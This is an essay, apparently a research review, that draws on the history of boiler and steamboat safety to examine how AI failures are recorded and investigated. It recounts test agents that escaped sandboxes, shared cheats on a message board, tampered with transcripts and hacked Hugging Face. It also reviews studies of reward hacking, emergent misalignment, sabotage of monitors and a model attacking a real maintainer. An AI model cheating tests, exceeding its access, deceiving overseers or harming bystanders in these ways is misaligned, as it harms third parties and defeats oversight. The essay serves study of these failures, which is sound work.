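
Explosions on the western rivers had already become less likely per mile travelled. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) combines counts of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Its figures imply 17 explosions in 1825–29 and 68 in 1847–51, so newspaper readers saw four times as many. Over the same period, travel grew from about 450 million person-miles to 7.8 billion, so the rate fell from 38 explosions per billion person-miles to about 9.

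A weak federal law of 1838 had no measurable effect. A stronger one in 1852 required boilers to pass a yearly test with water at one and a half times their working pressure, and it let inspectors license engineers. In 1853–60 the rate was about 2.3 per billion. Langlois and colleagues estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been more than four times as high as it was in 1853, and 1.7 times as high in 1860. The law may not account for all of this difference, because shortly before 1852 many boats had fitted pumps that kept feeding the boiler while the engine was stopped. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where the older pumps did not run.

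Many small improvements by boilermakers and mechanics seem a more likely cause of the early decline in boiler explosions than federal research. Langlois and colleagues describe these improvements, but suggest that the research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Their own evidence makes this doubtful. The Franklin Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The government circulated long extracts in 10,000 copies of another report in 1849, but by then the explosion rate had already fallen by about three quarters.

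Britain made its factory boilers safer with even less help from government. When an explosion killed someone, a coroner's jury usually returned a verdict of accidental death. Fairbairn complained that this prevented further inquiry. Two government departments each said boilers were the other's responsibility. In 1855 Fairbairn and a group of Manchester steam users set up an association to inspect members' boilers, partly to give the government no excuse to do it. In 1870 private inspectors still covered fewer than a fifth of British boilers.

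Yet deaths from boiler explosions fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to about 41 a year in 1878–85, while the use of boilers increased greatly. The decline began around 1870, and even the 1882 law only provided for inquiries after explosions. Bartrip lists possible reasons, including mild steel, better riveting, private inspection and more careful operators, but cannot separate their effects. The good record of inspected boilers is weak evidence that inspection worked, because owners who paid for it may already have been more careful.

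In the United States, an insurer, the Hartford company, did much of the boiler inspection from 1866. It counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, though *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives 159 explosions for that year. Boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. In 1915 inspectors found 3,371 fractured plates and boiler heads and classed 535 of them as dangerous. They had to judge the danger by experience, because nobody could yet calculate the critical length of a crack in steel.

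Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* records that Hartford had also drawn up standards for boilers in 1888, which the boiler makers' association adopted. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people, and ASME began work on a national code in 1911. The code later barred boilers with overlapping seams from operating at high pressure after twenty years, because cracks in the seams grow slowly and are hard to find (Farm Collector). Like the French coach operators who replaced axles after 60,000 km, ASME set a fixed limit because it could not predict how long any particular crack would take to grow.

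Engineers can therefore prevent many failures without a theory of fracture, as the ship repairs of the 1940s also suggest. But they needed many explosions to learn what worked, and they had to allow generous margins. A factory owner can usually accept a heavier boiler or an early replacement, but a rocket designer cannot accept much extra weight. Nuclear engineers could not learn by trial and error either, because nobody would tolerate several hundred burst reactors. The boiler code eventually adopted fracture toughness for reactor vessels.

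### The bias of studying a success

A list of conditions drawn from a successful field will probably include some that were present but did not contribute to its success. Bartrip notes the same problem in histories of Victorian reform, which concentrate on reforms that passed. Langlois and colleagues criticise an earlier history of steamboat safety for claiming that the free market failed and enlightened regulation replaced it, when travel had been getting safer all along.

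Hindsight also makes the right idea look easier to recognise than it was. In the mid-1950s, an engineer looking for a quantity that could be measured on a specimen and applied to a ship could have chosen Charpy energy, the nil-ductility temperature or Irwin's energy release rate, and the first two had more evidence from real steel behind them. Able researchers had also spent years on coaxing and the damage line. The advice to find a quantity that transfers is sound, but it would not have helped them decide which one to pick.

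The best check is to look at problems that had similar advantages but were not solved. Schütz names several, including corrosion fatigue, which researchers had studied since the 1920s, and fatigue at high temperature. From about 1965, American carmakers and universities worked together to predict fatigue life from the strain at a notch. Schütz calls the programme a complete failure because its predictions were wrong even for simplified loads. He favoured a rival German approach, so others might judge the programme less harshly. Still, researchers on these problems had money, specimens, testing machines and willing customers, and went decades without solving them.

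Even these are problems within a field that survived. When people abandon a technology after a few accidents, its engineers move on, and nobody may be left to write its history. This makes it especially hard to know whether many failures usually help a field or destroy it.

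## The record of AI failures, 2018–2026

AI developers have had many failures, and so far none has been bad enough to end the field. To learn from those failures as the ship investigators did, researchers also need preserved evidence, comparisons with cases that went well, data on how much AI systems are used, and an authority that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of reward-hacking cases drawn from published work and submissions from other researchers. In one well-known case, a program trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. The list showed that the problem occurred in many kinds of system. But like a collection of broken axles, it didn't show how many similar systems had worked as intended.

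### Databases built from news

The larger collections cover harm of all kinds, from wrongful arrests to chatbots that encourage suicide. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether to include it. They accept alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. 123 named contributors had sent in 84 percent of the submissions, mostly news articles they had happened to read.

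The OECD runs an automated monitor in which a language model sorts groups of news articles about the same event into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. In spring 2026 it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. These totals are inflated, because articles about one event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

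In September 2026, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues) combined both databases with a third, AIAAIC. Removing duplicates and reports without actual harm left 9,001 incidents since 2016. This is probably the best current count of publicly reported incidents, but it leaves out those that journalists never heard about.

A typical entry contains little that would help a researcher find the cause of a failure. In April 2026 a programming agent, an AI model that can run commands on its own, deleted the entire database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backups, in nine seconds. The monitor's entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), names the model and describes the 30-hour outage in a summary written by an AI. To find out why the agent deleted the data, an investigator would need its instructions, the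 commands it ran and the reasoning it wrote down. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four public collections and finds that only the AI Incident Database has fields for how an agent went wrong, and those are optional.

People also agree less about causes than about harms. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model label each incident by type of harm, victim and company, and compared its labels with a person's on 100 incidents. Agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, reports agreement of only 0.67 on how the system had failed, using a similar scale. That is below the usual threshold for firm conclusions. The two studies used different categories and coders, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But one would expect a difference in this direction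 from news reports, because journalists can usually establish who was hurt but rarely have access to the system.

### Transcripts and system cards

Some researchers have therefore looked for direct records of what the AI did. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts in which users shared their exchanges with AI systems. They looked for signs of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that users or developers do not want, and also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. In more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, they found 698 incidents, none of them catastrophic.

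A shared link to a conversation is good evidence because users cannot edit it. Screenshots are easier to fake, and users choose which part to show. The method also finds only behaviour that someone notices and posts about, so it will tend to miss the behaviour that is concealed most successfully.

Developers have much better records, because they can save everything a model does in testing. They publish some of what they find in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and test results. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly and knowingly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded the task and used some deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so METR concludes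 that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

Of the 44 cases, 18 came from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 from companies that asked not to be named. Anthropic may simply have published more than OpenAI, so these counts do not show that its models misbehave seven times as often. METR found more than 100 solutions that cheated in its own tests but kept only the most interesting cases. It says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

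Some developers use their failures to improve their tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This is close to what the Bureau of Standards did with ship steel, except that OpenAI built the model, investigated the failures and owns the evidence.

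### Exposure

None of these collections can show whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous per use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but the press stops covering failures once they are familiar. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much larger. Companies that count their own incidents also find more when they spend more on detection.

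Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month of their study as in the first, while posts discussing scheming increased only 1.7-fold. More discussion therefore does not fully explain the increase. But the incidents should be compared with the number of tasks people gave to AI agents, and the researchers did not have that number. If it also rose about fivefold, the agents were no more likely to scheme on a given task than before.

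Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when American users sought support about it. From surveys, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI, they estimated that users had 4 million conversations seeking such support in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. As had once happened with steamboat explosions, the estimated number with a harmful response rose, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the rate fell, from 60 percent to about 33 percent.

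This result is weaker than it looks. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's own figures for how often its models responded badly, so the falling rate is just the improvement OpenAI reported, applied to every company's chatbots. OpenAI also measured those rates on especially difficult conversations, so 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59 percent probability that use rose while the rate fell. The companies have better figures. In an afternoon, an AI company could probably compare its own models' failures with how much they were used, as the ship investigators compared fractures with months of service.

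### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of 2026 began at OpenAI during ExploitGym, a security test in which an agent must break into a practice program using one specified weakness. According to the test's creators, roughly 30 to 40 percent of the programs are impossible to break into that way. In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated computing environment, or sandbox. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next.

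Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that all the sandboxes shared. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and some assigned work to others. They soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that proved success, but they believed that a scoring program would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to try to learn how the scoring worked.

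OpenAI's own technical report shows that there had been warnings for two months. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and they shut it down, preserved its storage and fixed the flaws they knew about.

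Testing resumed on 7 July. Within two days agents had escaped through another flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the message board. Some of its staff had known about the messages for weeks, but this information had not reached the people who could act on it.

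Other companies had similar incidents. A news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), mentions recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In Meta's case, an outside testing company set up a test incorrectly, and the model reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system.

OpenAI responded partly by stopping work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. About a month after OpenAI announced the pause, a research model gained limited internet access again. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says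 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now runs frontier training with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These barriers can limit the damage even if no one knows why the failure started, like the slots that shipyards cut in decks.

### What outsiders could examine

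OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and agreed on seven questions in advance. Six of the questions were similar to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed.

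| Evidence or question | Access |
|---|---|
| The main message board | Studied about 1.2 million entries; checked the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher |
| Records of the agents' actions and reasoning | Received about 1,300 transcripts |
| OpenAI staff | Spoke in some depth with nine researchers |
| OpenAI's computer systems | No direct access, but could ask for more data |
| The main model involved | Could not run it |
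| Events before 26 June and after 13 July | Outside the agreed scope |
| How the behaviour arose in training | Outside the agreed scope |
| Whether it was part of a wider pattern | Outside the agreed scope |
| Safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs | Outside the agreed scope |

This was far more than a reader of system cards gets, and Wijk and colleagues call it an excellent precedent. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The complaint is fair about the investigation's scope, though the investigators say OpenAI made no unmarked redactions that mattered to their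 conclusions.

The exclusion of training matters most for finding a cause. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, as agents in one run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. If so, this is probably the most useful fact about the incident for anyone trying to prevent another, but the outside investigators had no opportunity to check it.

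In principle, AI researchers can record everything a model does, copy it exactly, and rerun it cheaply under slightly different conditions. The Hugging Face investigation shows that much of this ability can be lost in practice. In the notes to the version published by METR (2026), OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and restricted it from research access. This may well have been prudent, but it meant that nobody could run further tests on the model, as Williams and Ellinger could with bars cut from the fractured plates. For example, nobody could test whether the agents would still have cheated if every task had been possible.

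The logs were also incomplete. The transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board and did not give the times of individual actions. The agents had also tampered with some transcripts, having found a way to make them show one command while the computer ran another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such substitutions. Those the investigators found were small, obvious tests, apparently aimed at the scoring program and not at people, but successful tampering would by design be hard to find. Fracture investigators also work with damaged evidence, such as the corroded surface of a broken plate, but corrosion does not adapt to what they are looking for.

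The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to have AI agents read most of them, which cost about $400,000 in computing. The agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

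There was also no proper comparison group. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. Tens of thousands of other agents had taken the same kind of test, and comparing the two groups might have shown what led an agent to use the board. The ship study had the same gap, but the plates it lacked were on ships still at sea. OpenAI could have filled the gap just by running a different search, if it had kept the transcripts.

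A failure rate would be hard to state even with every transcript. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board (58 percent) joined the attack, but they recruited one another and shared tools. Counting them as 700 separate failures would exaggerate the evidence, as would counting each broken plate in one ship as a separate failure. For some purposes, the incident counts as a single failure in one very large test.

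### Who can demand evidence

No current law does for AI quite what the Coast Guard's 1943 order did for fractured ship steel. The new laws mostly require companies to describe what went wrong, while letting them keep the models and transcripts.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Mengesha and colleagues point out that both laws cover only a handful of developers and a narrow set of severe events, and that neither requires the reports to be made public. The California law covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if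 this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had to report it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to its AI Office and national authorities. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. Authorities do not have to publish these reports. OpenAI explains how it intends to meet such duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and cautions there that its older, voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

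The EU has the strongest formal powers to obtain evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, in which case the Act does not apply at the stage where the worst known escapes happened.

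In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used its general consumer-protection powers to investigate AI safety incidents. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was seeking documents on incidents and safeguards. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it would never volunteer. But the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of customers, and it has no duty to share the evidence with researchers.

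Outside auditors may eventually see more. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

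American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks, but this has produced little information about particular failures. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told investors before and after. In half of them, the company had never mentioned that type of risk. Filings mentioned it more often for system failures such as errors and security weaknesses, in 67 percent of cases. However, a general warning about the company's AI was enough to count as a mention. Only about 1 percent of incidents led a company to add details of the incident to its warning, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of incidents.

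### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. A full account of a break-in can help someone repeat it and may expose other victims. A risk specific to AI is that detailed reports of how agents cheated could help later models cheat, if the models are trained on the reports or find them online. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' ideas about how to fool the scoring program came partly from the published paper on ExploitGym. Developers also want to keep their training methods from competitors, and they have to protect users' private conversations.

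The case against secrecy is that each company can then learn only from its own accidents. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations gradually come to accept warning signs when nothing terrible follows, and that secrecy makes this easier. OpenAI's decision to let the June test continue looks like an example. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting of smaller incidents and an investigator like the American air-accident board, which is independent of both industry and regulator and publishes its findings in full. They chose their historical cases from famous disasters, so they cannot say how often such drift leads to disaster. But there is some evidence that disclosure works. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing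 that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

Confidentiality rules also affect what staff can tell outsiders. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

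Delaying publication can satisfy both sides when the secret is a security flaw. OpenAI told the maker of Artifactory about the first flaw on 6 July and published an account of it in August. Training methods are harder, because they may stay valuable to competitors for much longer than a software flaw stays open. An outside laboratory could study them in confidence and publish only its conclusions. The investigators at OpenAI worked under roughly this arrangement, but it lasted six days and excluded training.

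## AI misbehaviour reproduced in the laboratory, 2023–2026

Researchers who cannot rerun the model from an incident can try to make another model fail in the same way. Ship engineers faced a similar task and took fifteen years to break sound steel plate at low stress. Alignment researchers use "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, much as biologists use flies and mice to learn about people.

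In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed deliberately building misaligned models because there was almost no strong evidence about the failures that worried them most. One of these failures was a model that performs well in training so that it will be released, then pursues a different goal. Such a model would need several abilities at once, such as understanding its own situation and reasoning about deception, and Hubinger and colleagues suggested producing each separately before combining them. In one proposed experiment, a model learns that the person grading it likes short answers and knows no Spanish. The researchers then ask for a Spanish translation and see whether the model gives a short, wrong one.

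Researchers reproduced AI misbehaviour in the laboratory for political as well as scientific reasons. AI companies and governments might one day have to agree to a sacrifice, such as a pause in AI development, and would want to see real examples of misbehaviour first. A reader pointed out that the political and scientific aims could conflict, because a frightening demonstration may be easier to produce than an informative one.

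Hubinger and colleagues also hoped to use the amount of artificial help a model needed to produce a failure to estimate how close that failure was. Another reader replied that an experiment with any "spoonfeeding" gives little evidence about what a model would do without it. Ship researchers had a similar difficulty when they broke plates by first embrittling a patch of the metal, because this showed how a plate could break but not that any ship had broken that way.

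### Building a model organism

Researchers usually reproduce a misbehaviour by training a finished model further on conversations that show the behaviour, invented documents that describe it, or pairs of answers in which the preferred answer shows it.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to build 61 model organisms with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks with four tools that read a model's internal activity. The tools' success varied greatly with the training method, more than researchers had assumed it would. The tools often did worse when the quirk was in the model's original training data than when researchers added it afterwards.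 A fault in a commercial model would probably arise during ordinary training, so earlier successes with these tools may overstate how well they would detect one.

Extra training can also damage the model organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that an organism should keep its general abilities and write naturally, as well as show the intended behaviour. All eleven earlier studies they reviewed had measured the behaviour, but none had fully reported whether the organism could still hold an ordinary conversation. In one published set, conversation scores had fallen to 86 percent of the original model's, and scores for natural-looking reasoning to 47 percent. One organism, trained to answer only yes or no about buying a car, gave no reasons when asked for them. A detection tool might fail on a damaged organism but work on an undamaged one, or the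 reverse.

A more basic problem is that the dangerous future models these organisms are supposed to represent do not exist yet. Golechha, Black and Bloom point out in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that researchers therefore cannot check the likeness, as biologists can by comparing a mouse with a human. They suggest choosing organisms whose training resembles a plausible way for the real fault to arise. This is sensible, but much weaker than the argument for K, which gives a reason to expect the same stresses at two crack tips with the same K.

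### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and several other models on programming tasks whose answers contained security holes that nobody had asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The teaching case suggested that the misbehaviour came from the apparent bad intent rather than the faulty code itself.

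The size of the effect depends on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the misalignment rate was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6 percent on the 48 they had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts and measured the effect as the difference in misalignment between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. They reproduced it in GPT-4o. They also trained twelve open models, whose weights anyone can download, twice each. Only two showed the effect in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Another three showed it in one run. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training earlier would have avoided the effect while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill.

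Smaller models do misbehave after other kinds of training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training on insecure code had no effect on a 32-billion-weight model, but training on bad medical advice led it to give misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27 to 35 percent for models trained on medical, financial and sports data. Bad medical advice is already close to the harmful answers that the tests are designed to detect, so these models may not have had to generalise as far.

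Low rates are hard to interpret. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had AI judges score a fixed set of answers in different ways. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on the judge and the treatment of borderline scores. They also trained a small model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and about 5 percent of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Background of this size could account for most of a reported rate of 6 percent, but not of 30 percent. Apparent cures can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the length of the responses in the training data largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately.

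Developers of commercial models do not normally train them on thousands of insecure programs alone, but some bad examples may well end up in a much larger training set. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such mixtures in *Conditional misalignment*. When 20 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22 percent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt told it to format them as Python code. Another model, trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip but sometimes badly when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The teaching control also seemed aligned until Dubiński and colleagues put cues from its training prompts into the questions.

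These results make the experiment more relevant to commercial models, because they show how a model trained mostly on good data could have the fault and still pass the usual tests. They do not show that any released model has it.

### From cheating in training to other misbehaviour

In a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a model much closer to a production model. They trained it by reinforcement learning in programming environments that Anthropic used for its own products, and left three ways to cheat. For example, a program could exit before the tests ran and still get full marks. The model learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in other ways on six tests, which covered sabotage, disrupting a monitor and cooperating with malicious users. Preventing the cheating stopped this spread to other behaviour, as did telling the model during training that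 cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model about the cheats beforehand, either in its instructions or through invented documents mixed into its training data, much as engineers cut a notch in a test specimen so that a crack will start there. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get the model to discover cheats without this help.

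Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because they had neither Anthropic's environments nor the model's weights. In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a version with four open models. As a control, they trained the same models in the same way with the cheats disabled. All four models learned to use the cheats when the instructions described them, but only two did when the descriptions appeared only in documents. Those two models had average misalignment scores of about 6 to 13 percent across the tests, but most of that came from a single test, in which a model could frame a colleague. Two training runs of one model, differing only in their random starting point, scored 65 and 39 percent on that test. In two of the four models, misalignment increased after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning,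 which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their experiment.

Yudelson and Ivanov gave their two models no information about cheats, but the models found many. One replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated more in some unfamiliar environments, yet they showed almost no new misbehaviour on Anthropic's six tests. Both were capable of such misbehaviour, since they became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on bad examples, as Betley and colleagues had done.

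One possible explanation is that the other models learned from the documents to associate cheating with a bad character. If so, training a model on documents that present cheating as compatible with good behaviour should protect it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on about 56,000 such documents gave no protection. Yudelson and Ivanov also consider that their environments may have been too varied, or their training too weak. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which of them the spread depends on.

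If OpenAI's training did reinforce some of what the agents did in the Hugging Face attack, then reward hacking learned in training can contribute to serious misbehaviour outside it. But those agents were still trying to pass a test, so their behaviour fits a learned habit of cheating at least as well as a general change of character.

### Cheating copied from teammates

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also shared their methods on a message board. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and preregistered the design and predictions of each. The agents ran on unaltered released models, so special training for the experiments could not have distorted the results.

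Each agent received a programming problem with one test that only a wrong answer would pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

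This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because teams that had already produced a cheat may have been working on problems where cheating was easier. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the cheat in the record. On the main model, 44 percent of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, and 96 percent did when it contained one. The 44 percent was probably so high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, adding that sentence alone raised cheating from 4 agents in 68 to 30. Other models cheated less often when the record contained no accepted cheats. GPT-4.1 rose from 9 percent without a planted cheat to 86 percent with one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

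Agents seem to copy a cheat both because its acceptance makes it seem permitted and because it shows them how to pass. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In teams with one cheater whose work carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

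Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In smaller experiments, cheating had carried over to a new problem, but mostly within one continuous conversation.

Vaid's experiments resemble the Hugging Face incident fairly closely. Both involved impossible tasks and a shared record, and the effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack. In the incident, however, nobody had marked the attackers' methods as accepted, so seeing how to cheat probably mattered more than apparent permission. Also, the worst Vaid's agents could do was write a dishonest program. The experiments make it plausible that the message board increased the number of attackers,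 but they cannot show by how much.

### Rerunning a real attack

AISI had its own incident in July 2026 and handled the evidence in a similar way to Williams and Ellinger. During a security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Its reasoning described the people as simulated.

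Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the model from a summary of its work just before the attack. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions. To see what would make the model stop, they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real. After about four pieces, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not part of the task. But with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

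A mistaken belief about the maintainer therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour. Five other models, out of six, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This is the best of the four cases because the investigators began with the model that had failed and the record of its failure. However, it is only one incident, and they could not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

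Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, has no counterpart in steel. Researchers measure it with several methods, which give different results.

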